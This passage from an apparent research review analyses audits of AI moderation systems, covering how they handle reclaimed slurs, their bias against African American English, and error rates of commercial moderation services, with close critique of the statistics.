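Part of the contrast with IYKYK probably comes from how kappa was calculated. The annotators agreed on 83% of in-group posts, which would give an ordinary kappa of .80 only if chance agreement were 15%. But most in-group labels were "harmless", so two annotators would often have agreed by chance, and an ordinary kappa would probably be nearer .5. Dorn and colleagues may have used a version that gives partial credit when one annotator chose "uncertain", or calculated kappa after removing the 88 posts with opposite labels.

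Even the raw agreement was higher than in IYKYK, where two annotators agreed 47% to 70% of the time on whether to report a post, depending on the slur and the assumed author. The main reason is probably that the tasks differed. QueerReclaimLex gave annotators a written definition of harm that applied mostly to outsiders, so an annotator who followed it would rarely mark an in-group post as harmful, whatever they personally felt about the slur. IYKYK asked annotators for their personal reaction.

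The choice of posts also helped annotators agree in QueerReclaimLex. Its tweets had already seemed non-derogatory, and many posts were versions of the same sentence, so annotators who interpreted that sentence the same way could agree on several posts. IYKYK mixed friendly uses with open abuse and sentences written to be hard to classify. The annotators' backgrounds are a less likely explanation for the difference in agreement, since both studies recruited through Queer in AI.

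Low agreement is common in this field, but IYKYK's is unusually low. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) asked people inside and outside eight groups to rate how toxic a post would be to the group it mentioned. Alpha ranged from .30 for posts about LGBTQ people to .47 for posts about women. Unlike in IYKYK, the posts did not have to contain a slur, and annotators judged harm to the group rather than whether they themselves wanted the post reported.

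### Eight systems and one label

Chance and Chang tested four moderation systems and paired each with a related general-purpose model. They also included Perspective for comparison, counting an identity-attack score above 0.7 as a flag. The eight systems date from around 2024, so the results may not hold for the newest models.

The systems do not answer the same question. The general-purpose models could say whether a slur was "reclaimed" or "derogatory", but most of the moderation systems return only a score or a safety verdict. Chance and Chang converted these outputs into the same two labels:

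| Moderation system | Related general-purpose model | What counted as "derogatory" for the moderation system |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | GPT-4o | The label "derogatory" |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Llama 3.1 | An "unsafe" verdict |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Gemma 2 | A violation score above .5 |
| WildGuard (AllenAI) | WildLlama, which the audit calls WildChat | "Yes" to whether the post is a harmful request |

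Chance and Chang describe Omni-Moderation as generating labels and explanations, but OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists its outputs as flags, scores and the type of input that triggered them. OpenAI also offers a combined request in which a general-purpose model writes a reply and Omni-Moderation scores both the input and the reply. The audit mentions an "integrated configuration", so the labels attributed to Omni-Moderation may have come from a general-purpose model in such a request. That would explain why Omni-Moderation and GPT-4o behaved so similarly, and would mean that only three of the moderation systems produced their own verdicts.

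Chance and Chang based the reference labels on how annotators read each slur when assuming the author was in-group. They merged "pride" and "camaraderie" into "reclaimed", renamed "neither" as "derogatory", and took the majority label. About 59% of the posts were labeled "reclaimed".

These labels only roughly match the line between harmless and harmful. A post about cigarettes is neither reclaimed nor derogatory, but the scheme has to count it as one or the other. Some uses of the n-word, by contrast, may be both. Annotators called the word derogatory in 276 answers but chose "neither" in only 161, so in at least 115 answers the same annotator judged that a use could be reclaimed and was also derogatory. The annotators' answers about reporting would have tested moderation more directly, but the audit did not use them as reference labels.

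Chance and Chang calculated the audit's F1 scores with "reclaimed" as the positive class, whereas most tests of moderation use harmful speech. Recall in their audit is therefore the share of reclaimed posts that a system leaves alone, or one minus the usual false-positive rate.

WildGuard's F1 depends heavily on which class is treated as positive. The audit uses "reclaimed", and WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, so its F1 is 0. Its accuracy of .37 implies that it also flagged about 90% of the derogatory posts. If "derogatory" were the positive class, the same verdicts would have an F1 of about .54, while flagging every post would score .58. WildGuard is therefore a poor moderator of these posts under either convention, but only the audit's convention makes that obvious.

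### Agreement with the annotators

Agreement between the systems and the annotators' majority view, measured by kappa, ranged from −.10 to .30 across the three slurs. Labelling every post "reclaimed", and so flagging none, would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate than that, and only with extra instructions in the prompt.

Being built for moderation made no consistent difference to how well a system did. ShieldGemma had a higher F1 than Gemma 2, WildGuard did worse than WildChat, and the other two pairs were nearly tied. Perspective ranked near the bottom.

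The systems did worst on the n-word. Kappa was negative for every system except Llama 3.1, which reached only .04. F1 was also lowest for the n-word. Labelling posts at random would instead give the n-word the highest F1 when "reclaimed" is the positive class, because annotators chose a reclaimed reading in 73% of their answers about it, compared with 49% for the f-word and 36% for the b-word. The low F1 scores mean that the systems labelled many reclaimed uses of the n-word as derogatory.

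Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of both the n-word and the f-word at high rates. It nearly always classified flagged uses as hate, whether they were reclaimed or derogatory. Its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang argue that a faithful reading of this definition would not cover reclaimed slurs, so the fault lies in how the model applies it.

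ShieldGemma is a less clear case. The hate policy in Google's paper *ShieldGemma* (2024) gives racial slurs as an example of prohibited content but allows positive references to a protected group, so a reclaimed n-word could fall under either clause. Some of ShieldGemma's flags may therefore follow the policy as written, and fixing those would mean rewriting the policy.

Some of the moderation systems were also not designed for this task. Google trained ShieldGemma mainly on synthetic chatbot requests and replies, which its developers note differ significantly from what people write online. When they tested it on web text, they had to present each passage as a chatbot's reply to an empty prompt. WildGuard has a similar problem because it checks for a "harmful request", and a tweet is not a request. Its result is a reason not to use it this way on social media posts, but does not measure how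 well it protects a chatbot.

### What a near-chance score means when annotators disagree

Chance and Chang suggest that the systems' weakness on the n-word fits a wider pattern in which AI systems reflect the language of dominant groups, though they say their results cannot establish the cause. Another possible explanation for the low kappas is that the annotators disagreed with each other about the reference labels. They agreed with each other most on the b-word and least on the n-word, and the systems' agreement with them was also highest on the b-word and lowest on the n-word.

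A standard formula, the Spearman-Brown formula, estimates how reliable a panel's average answer is. If *k* is the number of annotators and alpha is their agreement, then:

reliability = *k* × alpha / (1 + (*k* − 1) × alpha)

The result is the expected correlation between this panel's average answers and those of a second, similar panel. Using the alphas for "reclaimed" against "neither", it is about .71 for the b-word and .39 for the f-word. For the n-word, alpha is slightly below zero, so the formula predicts no useful correlation. Even a second panel of Black annotators would probably match the first panel's majority no better than chance. A kappa near zero on the n-word is therefore almost no evidence of how well a system can recognise reclaimed uses.

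However, disagreement among annotators cannot explain the number of flags. Annotators may not agree on which n-word posts are reclaimed, but they chose a reclaimed reading almost three times out of four. A system that classified posts as reclaimed about as often would leave most of them up, even if it chose different ones. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, and the other systems had low F1 on the n-word. Both results show a real conflict with the annotators' views.

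In one part of the audit, Chance and Chang compared Omni-Moderation's hate and harassment scores with the share of annotators who considered each post derogatory, rather than with the majority vote. Reclaimed posts often received scores well above that share, while many derogatory b-word posts received scores near zero. The system thus made both kinds of error, although some of the low scores may be correct because hate and harassment are narrower categories than derogatory language.

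Another dataset, HateXplain, contains posts that annotators labelled hateful, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that classifiers were more than 22 percentage points less accurate on posts whose annotators had disagreed. The gap was 28 points for a model with a separate output for each annotator. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the gap arises because disputed posts are harder to classify or because their majority labels are less meaningful.

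In IYKYK, annotators disagreed about whether the slur was reclaimed in nearly nine out of ten posts. The audit's accuracy figures therefore can't be fairly compared with results from datasets where most labels are unanimous. A fairer baseline would be how often one annotator agrees with the majority of the others, but the audit does not report this.

### Adding definitions to the prompt

Chance and Chang also tested whether changing the prompt could steer the systems towards the community's view. In the plain prompt, they told each model it was a content moderation assistant and asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. In the steered prompt, they defined "reclaimed" as an expression of pride, camaraderie or in-group identity and "derogatory" as disparaging, and noted that in-group members can also be derogatory to each other.

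The steered prompt also called the model an expert in sociolinguistics and told it to assume that the author belonged to the community. The annotators had made the same assumption when they labelled the posts, but the plain prompt did not mention it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from telling the models what the annotators had assumed. A similar instruction was enough to make GPT-3.5 flag far fewer harmless in-group posts in QueerReclaimLex.

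F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, and fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. It also rose for ShieldGemma, for which Chance and Chang changed the policy instead of the general prompt. They did not steer Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard because they considered those systems' policies fixed.

To judge whether steering helped, Chance and Chang counted how many of the changed verdicts were now right, using 50% as the baseline for random changes. But 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so switching random posts from "derogatory" to "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time, and switching them the other way about 41%. The gap would be wider for the n-word, where a larger share of the posts were reclaimed.

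In the published results, GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 changed many of their verdicts on the n-word and were mostly right, while Llama 3.1 and WildChat were least accurate on that slur. The first three may simply have shifted towards answering "reclaimed" and the other two towards "derogatory". Better judgement could also produce these results, so the test doesn't show whether the definitions helped any model tell the two uses apart.

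The prompt had a clearer effect on the explanations. Chance and Chang looked for the most characteristic words in each set of explanations with a score that favours words common in one text but rare in others. With the steered prompt, words from the definitions, such as "identity", "camaraderie" and "low opinion", became prominent. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the steered prompt, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory.

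Under the plain prompt, the explanations had more often mentioned features of the posts, such as emoji, hashtags or an affectionate tone. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify decisions more than how they make them. The copied words are only modest evidence for this, because a person asked to apply a definition would probably repeat its terms too. Chance and Chang acknowledge that how deeply a model reasoned cannot be judged from its vocabulary.

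The models also classified each use of a slur into one of eight contexts, such as quotation, sarcasm or counterspeech. Adding definitions of the contexts raised Gemma 2's accuracy from .25 to .41 and GPT-4o's from .35 to .40. WildChat's fell from .28 to .05 because it assigned the same three contexts regardless of the post. Gemma 2's accuracy on the b-word also fell, from .41 to .23. Because more detailed instructions can make a model worse at a task it was doing comparatively well, a platform would need to test a new policy on each slur separately.

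### ShieldGemma's change of policy

ShieldGemma's F1 rose from .45 to .64 after Chance and Chang added a statement to its hate policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its average violation score fell by .13 for reclaimed posts and by .06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang describe this as a uniform downward shift that made the system more lenient but no better at distinguishing the two uses.

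Overall, scores fell about twice as far for reclaimed posts as for derogatory ones under the new policy, but part of that difference comes from the mix of slurs. Scores for the n-word fell by similar amounts in reclaimed (.15) and derogatory (.13) posts. Scores for the b-word barely moved, falling .02 in reclaimed posts and .05 in derogatory ones. The n-word is more common in reclaimed posts and the b-word in derogatory ones, so the overall averages would differ even if the new policy had the same effect on both uses of each slur.

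The f-word probably accounts for the rest. The text of the audit doesn't give its averages, but judging from the other figures, its scores fell by about .15 for reclaimed posts and .05 for derogatory ones. The exact values depend on how many posts of each slur the majority called reclaimed. If this estimate is right, the new policy somewhat separated the two uses of the f-word, did little to separate those of the n-word, and moved the b-word in the wrong direction. "Uniform" fairly describes the n-word results but is too strong for the audit as a whole.

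ShieldGemma's F1 could have risen just because it flagged fewer posts, so the rise alone does not show that it got better at recognizing reclaimed slurs. A system that guessed at random would have an F1 of .45 if it called 36% of the posts reclaimed and .64 if it called 70% reclaimed. Calling every post reclaimed would give .74, which is higher than ShieldGemma's F1 even with the new policy.

Chance and Chang point out that a fall of .13 changes a verdict only if the original score was between .50 and .63. If every post's score fell by .13, an operator could get the same verdicts by keeping the old policy and raising the threshold from .50 to .63. The amended policy would be better than a higher threshold only if it missed less abuse while wrongly flagging the same number of reclaimed posts. The audit does not include this comparison, and because scores for derogatory posts also fell, the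 amended policy probably let more abuse through than the old one did.

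## The same message in African American English

Every post in IYKYK contained one of three slurs. A dialect is a much broader cue, because it shapes the grammar and vocabulary of nearly everything its speakers write. If a moderation system associates African American English (AAE) with abuse, it may flag a harmless message that contains no slur.

Two studies in 2019 found that trained classifiers flagged tweets in AAE about twice as often as other tweets. In 2026, a test of 19 language models found that 18 of them were more likely to call a message toxic when it was written with AAE grammar. That test kept the content of each message fixed, so it isolates the effect of dialect. It had no labels of harm, so it can't be used to calculate precision, recall or false-positive rates.

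### Trained classifiers in 2019

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets often used to train classifiers. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a statistical model trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and census data to recognise words typical of Black or white areas. The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely crowdworkers were to have labelled it offensive in one collection (a correlation of .42) or abusive in the other (.35).

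The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The first labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, against 9.0% of the non-offensive tweets in white-aligned English. For the second classifier and the label "abusive", the figures were 26.0% and 4.5%. (These are not quite false-positive rates for harmless posts, because a tweet labelled as hate speech also counts as "non-offensive".)

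The first classifier also labeled only 1.1% of the offensive or hateful AAE tweets as harmless, compared with 7.9% of the white-aligned ones. It behaved as if it had a lower threshold for flagging AAE tweets.

These figures are accurate only if the crowdworkers' labels are correct, which is doubtful. Sap and colleagues asked new annotators to rate 1,351 tweets, and told some of them the likely dialect of each tweet or the likely race of its author. Annotators rated whether each tweet could be offensive to anyone, on a scale from 0 to 1. AAE tweets averaged .55 among annotators who had no such information and .44 among those told either the dialect or the race. If the original crowdworkers labelled harmless AAE tweets as offensive, the measured error rates are too low.

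According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a 2022 study by Sap and others found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would learn to wrongly flag AAE and to miss toxic anti-Black language.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple word-counting classifiers on five datasets and ran them on tweets by people who mostly used either Black-aligned or white-aligned language. One classifier labelled 17.3% of the Black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of the white-aligned ones offensive. Another labelled 17.8% and 8.0% abusive. The tweets were not labelled for harm, so part of the gap could reflect real differences in how much abuse the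 two groups of tweets contained.

A few words could also explain part of the gap. The n-word ending in "-a" appeared in about 2.25% of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, and "bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. The first of those two classifiers labelled nearly every tweet containing either word offensive or hateful, whoever wrote it. But it gave one of those labels to 22.2% of all Black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a gap of 13.8 percentage points. The two words can explain at most about 3.3 of those points, so the rest must come from other vocabulary, grammar or real differences in content.

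Dialect estimates pose another problem because they rely on word frequencies, and the same words may mark a tweet as both AAE and abusive. Sap and colleagues therefore also used tweets by people who had reported their own race. The gap was smaller but remained. Their first classifier assigned tweets by African American authors an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white authors.

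In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that a stronger classifier still flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of tweets by white authors. They then relabeled 954 "toxic" AAE training tweets as non-toxic because a classifier rated their machine translations into white-aligned English as harmless. After retraining, the rates were 10.6% and 6.9%. Relabeling reduced the gap more than any of the technical methods they tried, most of which left the labels unchanged.

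### Nineteen language models and twenty messages

Language models that moderate from a prompt don't need those labelled tweets, so they might have avoided the problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, between January and March 2026.

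He wrote 20 short messages and 15 personal introductions in Standard American English, then made an AAE version of each by applying up to nine grammatical rules. These included dropping "is" or "are", using "be" for habitual actions, using double negatives and replacing "isn't" with "ain't". The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text without being told its dialect. For the messages, they were asked whether the text was toxic and whether it expressed anger. The other 14 questions were about the introductions and covered traits such as intelligence and hireability.

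The outcome for each question is a gap in yes-rates:

gap = share of "yes" answers for the AAE versions − share of "yes" answers for the standard versions

The toxicity gap averaged +.091 across the 19 models and was positive for 18 of them. The anger gap averaged +.153 and was positive for all 19. After correction for multiple tests, the anger gap was statistically significant for nine models. Törnberg does not report how many toxicity gaps were significant. Across all 16 questions, 121 of the 304 results were significant. The six questions with published counts, including anger, account for 81 of these, leaving 40 for the other ten, including toxicity.

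Significance is hard to reach with only 20 pairs of messages. A gap of .091 is equivalent to about two messages changing from "no" to "yes". If exactly two changed this way and the rest stayed the same, the paired test Törnberg used would give a p-value of about .16. A nonsignificant result for one model is therefore weak evidence that dialect didn't affect its answers.

The agreement among 18 models is better evidence, but it doesn't amount to 18 independent confirmations because every model judged the same 20 messages. One or two messages that sounded harsher in AAE could have shifted all the models' judgments in the same direction. The models also judged texts in batches of ten that usually mixed the two dialects, whereas a moderation system usually judges one post at a time. The contrast within a batch may have widened or narrowed the gap. The three Gemini models answered only 75% to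 80% of the questions in the dialect experiment because they refused many about negative traits, so their toxicity results may be less reliable.

### Dialect, names and stated identity

Törnberg ran a second experiment in which only a first name hinted at race. The models read 211 short self-introductions with names typical of Black or white Americans, such as Darnell or Todd. The table compares the average gaps on five questions that both experiments used.

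| Question | AAE versus standard English | Black versus white names |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a professional tone | −.774 | −.009 |
| Is an educated speaker | −.688 | −.020 |
| Is hireable | −.305 | +.031 |
| Is self-disciplined | −.148 | −.060 |
| Is likely to be poor | +.078 | +.005 |

Dialect had a larger effect than names on every question, and its effect on hireability went in the opposite direction. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to correct for names, because bias against names is easy to spot and widely studied, but have largely left dialect alone. The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look because they concern style, and many readers associate professional writing with standard English. Self-discipline and hireability are not connected to grammar in this way.

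The names experiment had no question about toxicity. The closest question was whether the person was aggressive. The gap for Black names on that question was only +.012, though it was again in the same direction for 18 of 19 models. An audit that only swapped names could therefore find almost no gap in a model that treats AAE quite differently.

Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Who Speaks Matters*, made a more direct comparison for hate speech. They took 3,000 sentences and either put a phrase such as "The Indian person said" before each one or had Llama 3 8B rewrite it in a dialect. They counted how often a model's verdict changed. GPT-4 Turbo's verdict changed for 2.3% of sentences when the phrase named an African American speaker and for 8.5% when the sentence was rewritten in AAE. Two other models' verdicts also changed more often with the dialect, but Llama 3 8B's changed more often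 with the stated identity (24.0%) than with the dialect (14.4%).

These percentages count changes in both directions, so they aren't directly comparable to Törnberg's nine points. In most of the models, many verdicts changed from hateful to harmless. GPT-4 Turbo also changed its verdict more often for British English (10.5%) than for AAE, so much of the effect may come from rewriting a sentence in any dialect.

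The rewrites also did not always preserve the original meaning. The model added a remark about having no time for "mess" to "I would put it back in after the procedure", and Llama 3 8B classified the result as hateful. In 372 of the 15,000 rewrites, the model returned a refusal instead of a sentence. If Malik and colleagues left these in, some hateful sentences became harmless only because a refusal had replaced the hateful text.

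Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. In some conditions the user stated an identity ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive"), and in others the instruction was in AAE or Singaporean English. Stating a Black identity made the models refuse more often, while the dialects reduced refusals to nearly zero.

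This is compatible with Törnberg's result, since refusing to write about a topic and labelling someone's message toxic are different decisions. But it means that a test with stated identities cannot replace a test with dialect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) describes a similar split. The models in that study expressed fairly positive stereotypes when a prompt mentioned African Americans and negative ones when the prompt only contained their dialect.

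### From a gap in answers to extra flags

The answers in Törnberg's test are yes or no, so if a platform flags every message the model labels toxic, the gap in yes-rates is also the gap in flag rates. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10 of 100 harmless messages in standard English. With a gap of .091, it would flag about 19 of the same messages in AAE, raising the false-positive rate from 10% to about 19%.

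An increase in the false-positive rate matters most where abuse is rare. In a community where 5% of posts are harmful, a system with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of 49%. If the false-positive rate rises by 9.1 points and recall stays the same, precision falls to 25%, so three out of four flags are wrong.

This assumes that all the messages are harmless, and Törnberg's may not be. They express confrontation or frustration, and someone might reasonably call some of them toxic in either dialect. If *b* is the share of harmful messages, the gap combines two changes:

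gap = *b* × (change in recall) + (1 − *b*) × (change in false-positive rate)

If half the messages were harmful, the same gap of .091 could mean that recall rose by 18 points and no harmless message was wrongly flagged, or that recall didn't change and the false-positive rate rose by 18 points. Without labels, there is no way to tell which happened. In either case, the model treats two versions of the same message differently, which is a fault in itself.

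*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used pairs labeled as harmful or harmless, but it tested filters for image generators, not moderators of posts. GPT-5.4 translated 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless image prompts into five dialects. One filter, a small trained classifier called NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English and 32.4% in African American English. Its recall also rose, from 71.6% to 88.1%. At those rates, its precision on this set would have fallen from 81% to 72%.

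OpenAI's Moderation API made the opposite error, catching 30.0% of the harmful prompts in standard English and 26.9% in AAE. Counting only wrongful flags would not have revealed this difference.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the filters were reacting only to unusual spelling. They added random typos to the standard prompts until a language encoder rated the misspelled prompts as different from the originals as the dialect versions were. The typos did not reproduce the effect, which suggests that the filters were responding to features of the dialects.

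### When the system returns a score

The same gap in average scores can produce different numbers of extra flags, depending on the threshold and how the gap is spread across messages. If 100 harmless messages all score .30 in standard English and .39 in AAE, the average gap is .09. A threshold of .50 produces no extra flags, and a threshold of .35 produces 100. If instead nine of the messages score 0 in standard English and 1 in AAE, and the rest score 0 in both, the average gap is still .09, but there are nine extra flags at every threshold.

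Both cases follow a general rule. For scores between 0 and 1, the average score equals the share of posts above the threshold, averaged over every possible threshold *t*:

average score = ∫₀¹ (share of posts scoring above *t*) d*t*

A gap in average scores equals the gap in flag rates averaged across all thresholds. The gap at the threshold a platform uses may be larger or smaller.

Results from Kim and colleagues show that a filter's average score and its flag rate can move in opposite directions. For harmless prompts in AAE, NSFW-T's average score rose by .14 and its flag rate at a threshold of .50 rose by a similar 16.8 percentage points. LatentGuard, another filter, gave harmless prompts higher scores on average after translation into Chicano English, a variety spoken by many Mexican Americans, but flagged about one percentage point fewer of them because few of the higher scores crossed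 its threshold.

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, plotted flag rates across all thresholds for an older classifier, toxic-bert, on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity score was .279 for the AAE tweets and .148 for the others. Averaged over all thresholds, the flag rate was 13.1 percentage points higher for AAE. It was higher at every threshold except the extremes, so changing the threshold could reduce the gap but not reverse it. However, Ghimire treated all the tweets as harmless, and the two sets had different content, so these aren't true false-positive rates.

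### Constructed and natural AAE

Törnberg's nine rules change grammar but leave out most of the vocabulary and spelling of AAE online. Sap and colleagues give an example that the rules would not produce. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although AAE speakers understand the second sentence as harmless.

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, found that swear words affect whether classifiers label AAE text as hate speech. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, broadly reproduced the result, but the size of the effect depended on how they replaced the swear words. Törnberg's +.091 measures grammar alone, so it may be too low for everyday AAE.

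*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) also reports that constructed AAE understates the effects of the real dialect. The paper introduces a dataset that pairs each of 17,479 real tweets with a machine translation into standard English. Three native speakers checked 2,000 of the examples. Six open language models gave the two versions different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. These figures measure sentiment rather than toxicity, and they do not show which version a model judged more harshly.

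When the African American English tweets are real, the problem lies in their translation into standard English, which can remove a swear word along with the dialect. For example, GPT-3 changed an n-word to "guy" in a translation for Zhou and colleagues. The two versions then differ in more than grammar, and some people would say the content has changed.

AAE written by a language model may instead exaggerate the dialect. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black American annotators rated whether texts sounded like something a Black American would say. Real tweets averaged −.30, on the "disagree" side of the scale, while continuations by the models Mixtral and GPT averaged +.37 and +.79. A moderation system given model-written AAE may therefore be reacting partly to the exaggeration. This concern applies to the experiments by Malik and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, but less to Törnberg's,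 which used fixed rules to change the text.

Natural posts avoid both problems but give researchers less control over content. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) tried to recover some of that control by adjusting statistically for grammar, word categories and meaning in YouTube comments, tweets and transcripts of spoken interviews. Most of the scoring tools, which included Perspective and Detoxify, were still biased against AAE expressions in most settings. A higher rate of real abuse could explain the bias on social media, so it is useful that the interviews show it too.

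Resende's tools are trained classifiers or older scoring methods, as are those that Sap, Davidson, Zhou and Ghimire tested on natural tweets. Törnberg tested recent language models, but on constructed text. None of these studies ran recent language models as moderators on natural AAE posts that speakers of the dialect had labelled for harm, so such a model's false-positive rate on everyday AAE remains unmeasured.

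## Commercial moderation services compared

Dialect gives some information about a post's author, but the main audits of commercial services group posts by who is mentioned, because most datasets record a post's target and not its author. These audits can show that a service often flags harmless posts about gay people, but not how often it flags posts by gay people.

The studies still show that a single service can flag many harmless posts about a group and also miss hate against the same group. They also show that services disagree so widely that a platform's choice of vendor can determine whether a post stays up. The exact error rates are less certain because they depend on the threshold and on which of a service's scores the researchers counted as hate.

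### Five services and four datasets

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. Google described its Natural Language API as a version of PaLM 2, a large language model. Jigsaw described Perspective as classifiers based on BERT, a much smaller and older language model. OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft did not disclose what kind of model they used, so the audit cannot show whether large language models moderate better than older classifiers.

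Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit hate. Comments in Civil Comments average 48 words, and HateXplain's posts are shorter. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implicit hate. ToxiGen also contains implicit hate, much of it written by a language model. The table gives each service's false-positive rate, then its false-negative rate.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
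|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| Google Natural Language | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |

(OpenAI's 33% on ToxiGen is probably an error. Half the posts were harmful and the published accuracy is 70.3%, which would require a false-negative rate of about 54%.)

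The balance of errors depended on both the service and the type of speech. On HateXplain, every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts and missed at most 21% of the harmful ones. On ToxiGen, every service except Google flagged far fewer harmless posts, but most missed more than half of the hateful ones.

The choice of service matters even more when abuse is rare. If 500 of 10,000 comments were harmful and the Civil Comments rates held, Perspective would flag about 710, and 56% of those flags would be correct. Google would flag about 6,040, and 8% would be correct. Perspective may have had an advantage because its developer, Jigsaw, also released Civil Comments.

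Some of the errors come from the threshold above which a post is flagged. AUC doesn't depend on that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is chance. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 83%, yet it missed three-quarters of the hate there. It usually scored harmful posts higher than harmless ones, but most harmful posts still fell below the threshold, so a lower one would have caught more of them.

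### Testing for reliance on identity words

To find out whether the services were reacting to the names of groups, Hartmann and colleagues changed one identity word in a sentence and compared the scores. "Being gay is great" became "Being straight is great", for example. The outcome for each pair is:

gap = score with the majority group's name − score with the minority group's name

A negative gap means that naming the minority raised the score. The researchers used 34 word pairs in 25,738 pairs of very short artificial sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain posts.

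The gap was negative for LGBTQ words in every service and both sets of sentences. It averaged −.24 for "gay" but only −.05 for the label "LGBTQ+", so the problem lay more with particular words than with the topic. Words for Latino and Asian people produced little or no negative gap, and often scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service had the smallest gaps overall. These gaps in scores don't measure how many more posts a service would flag.

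The researchers also estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong verdict by masking words in different combinations and measuring how the score changed. Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" were among the largest contributors to wrongful flags. The largest contributors to failures to flag included harmless or positive words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave".

Amazon's results show how both errors can affect the same group. Its service had the largest negative gaps of all for Jewish and Muslim words in harmless sentences. About 15% of the missed hateful posts that the researchers examined used a less familiar term for the target, such as a slur for Jews or Muslims. A service that treats a group's ordinary name as a sign of hate will flag harmless posts that contain the name, and it may miss hateful posts that use another term.

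### Errors by target group

Hartmann and colleagues published AUC for each target group but false-positive rates only for the most extreme cases. Google's false-positive rate reached 99% on ToxiGen, where its worst results were for posts about Jewish people and disabled people. Google flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen posts about Jewish people, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 that were harmless.

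These results may reflect the audit's scoring more than how Google detects hate. Google's service returns separate scores for topics such as religion, health, finance and weapons, as well as for insults and toxicity. The researchers chose the categories that best matched each dataset and took the highest score. If they included the topic categories, a harmless post about Judaism could count as hateful for being about religion, and one about disability for being about health. The words that contributed most to Google's wrongful flags included "tax" and "weapon", which suggests that the topic categories were included.

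This would also explain a result that puzzled the researchers. Google often flagged harmless posts about Muslims, but replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" barely changed its scores. Both words would raise a score for religion. A platform that used only Google's toxicity and insult scores might therefore wrongly flag far fewer posts.

Microsoft's categories cover only sexual, offensive and profane content, so this explanation does not apply to its errors. Its AUC for ToxiGen posts about LGBTQ people was 49%, against 86% for OpenAI. Half the posts in each of these tests came from the dataset as a whole, so the figures do not describe the group's posts alone. An AUC of 49% is no better than chance, and at that level changing the threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. Most services were especially likely to miss hate against disabled people, and Microsoft's also tended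 to miss hate against Asian and Latino people.

### Reclaimed slurs and implicit hate

Two of the researchers read a sample of the errors on HateXplain and ToxiGen (928 wrongful flags and 1,086 misses) and sorted them by type. Reclaimed slurs accounted for 10% of OpenAI's wrongful flags, 6% of Amazon's, 4% of Microsoft's and none of Google's or Perspective's. Calculating each service's false-positive rate for reclaimed slurs would also require knowing how many it left unflagged.

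Perspective's zero for reclaimed slurs is especially easy to misread because 23% of its wrongful flags were for slurs or profanity in a non-hateful or exaggerated context, a category that is hard to distinguish from reclaimed slurs. Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% of Perspective's wrongful flags and 27% of Microsoft's. Counterspeech made up 6% to 9% of each service's wrongful flags.

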